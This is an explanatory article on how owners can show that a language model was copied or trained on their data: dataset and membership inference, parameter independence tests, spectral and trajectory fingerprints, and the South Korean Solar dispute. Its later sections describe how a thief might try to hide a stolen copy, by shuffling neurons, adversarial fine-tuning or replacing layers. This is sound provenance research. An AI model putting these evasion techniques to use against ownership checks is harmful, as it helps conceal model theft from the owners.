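A dispute in South Korea in January 2026 shows how an accusation can go wrong when the accuser doesn't compare the suspect model with independent ones. The dispute was about parameters rather than private training data, but the mistake was similar. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of a Korean AI start-up, claimed that the company Upstage had derived its language model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model published by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to KoreaTechDesk, Ko reported a cosine similarity of 96.8% between some of the two models' parameters and suggested that Upstage might have fine-tuned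 the Chinese model instead of developing its own.

Upstage was one of five teams in a project to develop independent Korean models, and one team was to be eliminated that month, Digital Today reported. The company held a public meeting in Seoul to defend its work, and outside researchers also questioned the claim.

Ko compared the LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals inside a network. Developers usually set them to 1 at the start of training, and most remain positive. This alone makes the cosine similarity high. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, although one rises where the other falls. Their Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average before comparing the lists, is −1.

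Ko's company, Sionic AI, then re-examined the evidence in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It added INTELLECT-3, a model known to be a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi, an independent model from Microsoft.

| Models compared | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Derived by fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
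| Phi and Solar | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By the original measure, Phi resembled both models more than they resembled each other. Sionic AI withdrew the argument and concluded that the similarity was no greater than that between independently developed models. It also cautioned that LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002% of a model of this size, so they cannot settle the question. Ko could have run the check against Phi before making the accusation, since it needed only published files.

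## Stolen language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It has no boundary between classes such as "cat" and "dog" that a verifier could measure, so dataset inference for language models checks whether the suspect model predicts the owner's private texts unusually well. Text is also much easier for a thief to get than blood cell images, and a stolen language model can write more of it.

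### From margins to probabilities

The most common measure of how well a model predicts a text is perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a short text, its perplexity on that text is 4, as if it had picked each token from four equally likely ones. JetBrains' *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks* explains that a low perplexity can be a clue that the model trained on the text. But simple, predictable texts have a low perplexity under any good model.

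The clue is also faint because developers usually train large models on trillions of tokens, most of which the model sees only once. JetBrains notes that fine-tuned models memorise more, because developers train them on much smaller datasets and often repeat the data several times.

Another reason fine-tuning data is probably better evidence of theft is that much of the text in the first stage of training comes from the public web, and an honest competitor may have trained on the same pages. A test could correctly detect those pages in the competitor's model, but that would not show that the model was stolen. To show theft, the owner needs texts that no competitor could have obtained honestly.

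### Dataset inference for text

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, adapted the original test to language models. They had in mind a writer who suspects a company of training on their books, but the owner of a stolen model can use the same procedure. It combines 52 membership scores, many of which are variants of a few ideas:

- The perplexity of the text.
- The average log-probability of its least likely tokens. Rare words are hard to predict unless the model has seen the text.
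- The perplexity compared with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, which corrects for repetitive writing.
- The change in perplexity after someone adds typos, swaps in synonyms or deletes words. A text the model trained on should suffer more.
- The perplexity compared with that of another model that did not train on the text.

The test then works as follows:

1. The owner supplies private training texts, along with held-out texts from the same source that the model never trained on. The verifier splits each set into parts A and B.
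2. The verifier calculates all the scores for the texts in both A parts, using the suspect model.
3. A linear regression learns how to weight the scores so that training texts come out near 0 and held-out texts near 1.
4. The verifier applies these weights to the B parts, and a one-sided t-test checks whether the training texts score lower on average.
5. The verifier repeats the procedure with ten random splits and combines the p-values.

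The regression is necessary because no single score works for every kind of text. A score based on replacing words with synonyms, for instance, worked well for philosophy papers but was worse than random for medical abstracts.

In the original test, the regressor learned from the owner's model, which may be why adversarial training could mislead it. Here the regression learns from the suspect model, so a thief cannot defeat it just by shifting all the scores. But it will also detect any difference between the two sets of texts, whether or not training caused it.

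The combined p-value is

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

The combined value can never be smaller than the largest of the ten results, and ten results of 0.01 combine to about 0.096. This rule is much stricter than the harmonic mean used in the 2021 experiments, which a single very small value could dominate.

Maini and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models, on 20 parts of the Pile, a text collection with known training and held-out portions. With 1,000 texts from each portion, the largest model gave a p-value below 0.1 for all 20 parts, and often below 10⁻³⁰. When both sets of texts came from the held-out portion, every p-value was above 0.5, partly because the strict combination rule gives a false positive only if all ten splits have a p-value below 0.1. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. The evidence was stronger for larger models and for models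 whose training data contained duplicates.

The verifier needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to a given text. Getting them does not require access to the model's parameters, but many chatbots do not provide them. Maini and colleagues expect a court or another neutral party to obtain them.

### The need for comparable text

The same paper shows how easily an unsuitable comparison can mislead. An earlier study had tested one of the scores on Wikipedia articles from before and after 2023. The score separated the older articles from the newer ones with an AUC of about 0.7, which seemed to show that it could identify training data. Maini and colleagues replaced the older articles with others from the same period that the models had never trained on, and the AUC was still 0.7, so the score had been separating the articles by age.

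Differences in subject have an even larger effect. In *WildTrace* (2026), a membership score separated mathematical texts from question-and-answer texts with an AUC of 0.95, although the model had trained on neither. Some differences are harder to notice. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) includes a deliberately mismatched set of academic papers whose average date is almost nine years earlier but whose vocabulary is nearly the same, so an owner who compared only the words might consider the two sets equivalent.

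Dataset inference can give a false positive even when the data are split at random. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, divided them at random and fine-tuned a small model on 450 of them. They then used dataset inference to compare two groups of posts that the model had not trained on. The test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on one of the groups, with p-values of 0.002 or less. A separate classifier could barely distinguish the two groups by their text, with an AUC between 52% and 59%.

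The researchers had taken several passages from each post. Passages from one post share a subject and vocabulary, so they provide less independent evidence than the t-test assumes. Taking one passage per document should reduce the problem, and the owner of a large training set can do this more easily than a blogger can. Model developers also often set aside texts before training to measure progress, so they may already have the held-out texts the test needs. Authors often have none, and *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that the source of a dataset may no longer be available to supply more.

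Zhao and colleagues therefore generate the held-out texts. They cut the owner's documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle the passages and fine-tune a language model on some of them. The model receives the first half of each remaining passage and generates a new second half. The original second halves serve as the suspected training texts and the generated ones as the held-out texts.

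Paraphrasing the passages with GPT-4 worked badly, because a classifier recognised the paraphrases with an AUC of 99%. GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". For the generated endings, the AUC was only 52.2%, but even this small difference caused false positives. The researchers corrected for it by training two classifiers to distinguish real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the scores improve the classification, the suspect model was probably trained on the real endings.

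This corrected the error on the blog posts, with p-values of 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for others. It also gave the right answer for 16 parts of the Pile at the 5% level. At the 10% level that Maini and colleagues used, it would have produced four false positives.

A later audit was less favourable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three detection methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. Dataset inference did well when it had properly matched texts from the Pile, with 28 of 32 results correct and no false positives. It did worse on OLMo 2, an open model with published training data. The researchers compared the training and test questions of two standard exams for language models, neither of which OLMo 2 had trained on. Dataset inference wrongly flagged the training questions of both exams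 in all three sizes of the model.

Using generated texts also requires a lot of data. With 2,000 documents per collection, the synthetic method was right in 12 of 32 cases, fewer than the 16 it would have gotten right by never accusing anyone. When the generator had trained on nearly the whole collection, the method was right in 23 cases, and all its errors were missed detections.

Fine-tuning a model on a dataset also does not guarantee that dataset inference will detect that dataset. Zarzecki and colleagues tested seven medical models on two sets of exam questions used to train them. Dataset inference detected one set in four of the models and the other in none. An owner with a small private dataset may therefore be unable to detect it even in an unaltered copy of their model.

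JetBrains describes a more sensitive measurement for fine-tuned models that uses only the tokens the model predicts wrongly. It compares the probability the model assigns to the correct token with the probability assigned before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning tends to raise this probability in the texts it used, even if another token remains more likely. In the company's experiments, the method detected up to nine times as many training texts as common alternatives at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It tests one text at a time, but an owner could presumably use it as another score in dataset inference.

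### The thief's supply of text

Szyller and colleagues argued that the holder of an exact copy might lack the data to retrain it. This seems unlikely for a general-purpose language model, because anyone can download large collections of text, including ready-made examples for fine-tuning. The thief can also use the stolen model to generate more training data, much as the thief of an image generator can.

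Membership inference research already uses this second source. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) describes an attack called SPV-MIA, which prompts a model for text and trains a comparison model on the output. The attack assumes that this output resembles the model's training data, but Wu and Cao caution that it may resemble that data too closely. A thief would face the same difficulty, because fine-tuning a copy on its own output, unlike fine-tuning it on public text, might reinforce the trace the thief wants to remove.

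The argument is stronger for specialised models. A thief who steals a model fine-tuned on hospital notes may have no similar notes, and retraining the model on web pages could remove some of its medical skill. But the thief would still have fluent text for retraining, whereas someone who stole a blood cell classifier might have only photographs of animals.

A thief with enough text might still fail to hide a model's origin. These studies of dataset inference tested language models only as their developers had trained them, not copies altered to disguise the theft, so we don't know how much further training it would take to remove the trace of private texts, or how much the model's abilities would suffer. Researchers have tested disguised copies only with methods that examine the model's internals.

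### Testing for a common starting point

Developers set a model's parameters to random numbers before training. Two models trained from different random numbers should not resemble each other in detail, even if their developers used the same data. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this to test whether two models started from the same random numbers.

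The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 17 in one model should resemble neuron 17 in an unrelated model no more than it resembles any other neuron in that layer. If one model was derived from the other, the two neurons started out identical, and further training usually leaves them similar.

The simplest version of the test measures the similarity between the two models' parameters, then shuffles the neurons of one model and measures it again. If the models are unrelated, the original order should match no better than a random one. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100.

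This comparison would have prevented the mistake in the Solar dispute. Shuffling the disputed weights would have left their cosine similarity about as high, showing that the similarity was not evidence of copying.

A faster version pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. It then checks whether the pairs follow the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

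r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of neurons and dᵢ is the difference in position between the two neurons in pair i. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and the matching keeps the first two in place but swaps the last two. The sum of the squared differences is 2, so r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. In a real layer with thousands of neurons, even a much weaker correlation would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The test combines the results from all the layers into one p-value.

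Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same design as the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, which formed 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The test identified all 69, with p-values too small for the computer to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷). One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third of the amount used to train Llama 2.

The researchers also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. Comparing it with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave a p-value just as small, while two unrelated models of the same design gave 0.57 and 0.54. The leaked model therefore descends from Llama 2. Meta had published Llama 2, so the result does not show that anybody stole it. The test also cannot determine which of two models was derived from the other, or whether both came from a common ancestor, so an owner still has to prove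 which model came first and whether the other party had permission to use it.

By this definition, a student model with its own random starting point is independent, even if it learned everything from the stolen model. A thief who distils the copy can therefore avoid the test, as with the diffusion models discussed earlier.

### Why reordering does not fool the better tests

The tests above would miss a stolen model if the thief had shuffled its neurons. But they would not implicate an innocent developer, because their p-values remain valid whatever that developer did to their own model.

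Zhu and colleagues solved this with a property of a common type of layer, which computes

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

G and U are two tables of weights, σ is a simple function applied to each number, and ⊙ multiplies the two resulting lists entry by entry. D turns the products into the layer's output. Because the entries are paired by position, a thief who reorders G has to reorder U in the same way or the model will stop working properly.

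The robust test pairs the neurons of the two models twice, once using the outputs of G and once using those of U. The two pairings should match if the models are related and differ if they are not. The thief's reordering of neurons changes both pairings in the same way, so it does not affect the result.

This version has no mathematical guarantee, but it identified all the related pairs, and its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as proper p-values should be. It also works on models of different sizes. For example, it showed which layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model Meta had reused in a smaller one.

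The researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starting points and compared them at four stages of training. The robust test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and finally 0.03, which would count as a false positive at the 5% level. That result could easily be due to chance, since they compared only one pair of models, but a longer training run would show whether the decline continues.

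Other methods look for quantities that a reordering cannot change. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) multiplies pairs of weight tables from the model's attention layers, which control how it combines information from different tokens. Suppose a thief shuffles the columns of two such tables, A and B, with the same permutation P. Then

(AP)(BP)ᵀ = APPᵀBᵀ = ABᵀ

so the shuffle cancels out. Doubling A and halving B has no effect on the product either. The method then records the product's singular values, which describe how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. These stay the same even if the thief also reorders the rows.

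*SELF* (2025) uses singular values and the related eigenvalues, needs only some of the parameters, and reports recognising copies that had been pruned or merged with other models. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, use singular values from one type of weight table in each layer and do not need to run the model. The independence tests need the parameters of both models. A thief who offers the copy only as an online service can therefore avoid all of these tests until a court orders access.

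### How often the tests are wrong

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on 56 models from seven families. Each method gave pairs of models a similarity score, and the researchers counted two models as related if the score was at least 0.5. The last method in the table, TrFP, is their own.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs identified | Unrelated pairs cleared |
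|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | The parameters in their stored order | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Products of weight tables | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal signals produced by the same texts | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Internal signals related to chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between contrasting texts | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | How the internal signals change from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

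The three methods with many false positives use a similarity measure called CKA. Tang and colleagues found that with 200 texts and signals of 8,192 numbers each, CKA gives two sets of random noise a similarity of 0.976. A corrected formula reduces this to 0.001. Even with the correction, seven unrelated language models had an average similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for untrained models of the same designs. Training on similar text apparently makes models more alike internally, which is also a problem for dataset inference. *FNF* (2026) likewise found high CKA scores between clearly unrelated models.

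The fixed threshold makes some methods look worse than they need to. AttnDiff gave related models an average score of 0.988 and unrelated ones 0.751, so a higher threshold would clear many more innocent developers. REEF's scores for the two groups overlap, and no threshold would separate them completely.

TrFP's perfect result is also less certain than it appears. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) cautions that its own 84 unrelated pairs come from only three original models, which limits how precisely anyone can estimate the error rate. The comparison here has the same limitation, because its 672 unrelated pairs come from seven families, which form only 21 different combinations. Even if those 21 were fully independent, finding no false positives among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. The basic independence test does not have this problem because its false positive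 rate follows from a proof instead of a count.

Both heavy fine-tuning and pruning can make the parameter methods miss related models. A descendant of Llama 2 that was trained on another 500 billion tokens of computer code scored 0.53 on PCS and 0.02 on ICS for similarity to the original, but 0.999 on TrFP. Six smaller models pruned from Llama 2 all scored 0.03 or less on PCS, and five scored below 0.5 on ICS, but all scored at least 0.88 on TrFP. Reordering the parameters reduced PCS to below 0.1 in both models tested and had almost no effect on the other methods. Zhu and colleagues found other changes that preserve a model's answers and defeat ICS but not their own robust test.

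Two models can also be similar after fine-tuning without either being stolen. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compared true descendants of a model with impostors that had a different origin but were later trained on the same text. The older methods mostly responded to the type of text, while a fingerprint that depends on the random initialization identified the true descendants.

### Copies trained to hide their origin

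TrFP passes a set of texts through the model and follows the list of numbers, h, that each layer hands to the next. For every layer, it records the relative size of the change:

‖h_new − h_old‖ / ‖h_old‖

It also records how this differs from the previous layer and how far the list has moved from its starting point. These are all lengths, so reordering the numbers does not change them. The verifier needs access to the suspect's internal signals, and the owner keeps the choice of texts secret.

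Tang and colleagues tested this method against a thief who knows exactly how it works. The thief fine-tunes the stolen model to minimise

task loss + λ × similarity to the original

The first term keeps the model useful, the second disguises it, and λ sets the balance between them. The thief used Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, for the task and 200 questions from another public dataset to measure the similarity, and so needed no private data.

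The similarity quickly fell towards −1, the lowest possible value, on the thief's own questions, but it stayed above 0.5 throughout on the owner's secret texts, so the test still identified the copy. Increasing λ had little further effect on the result for the secret texts but made the model considerably worse at its task.

The disguise failed because the thief did not know which texts the owner would use, not for lack of training data. *Membership is Ownership* relies on a similar secret for image generators. If the suspect saw the texts during the test, the owner would need new ones for the next dispute, as with private images.

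The experiment covered two models and 1,000 steps of fine-tuning that trained only a small set of added parameters. A thief who trained all the parameters for longer, and against many kinds of text, might do better. Tang and colleagues leave stronger attacks to future work.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated a thief who replaces parts of the copy. They discarded one of the 32 main processing layers of Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and trained a new layer to reproduce the old one's outputs. The new layer was twice as wide and started from random weights. The training inputs were random numbers, so the thief would need no text. They repeated this for each layer, and the robust test still matched every replacement to the corresponding layer of Llama 2. They did not replace all the layers at once or train the copy to make the two pairings of neurons disagree.
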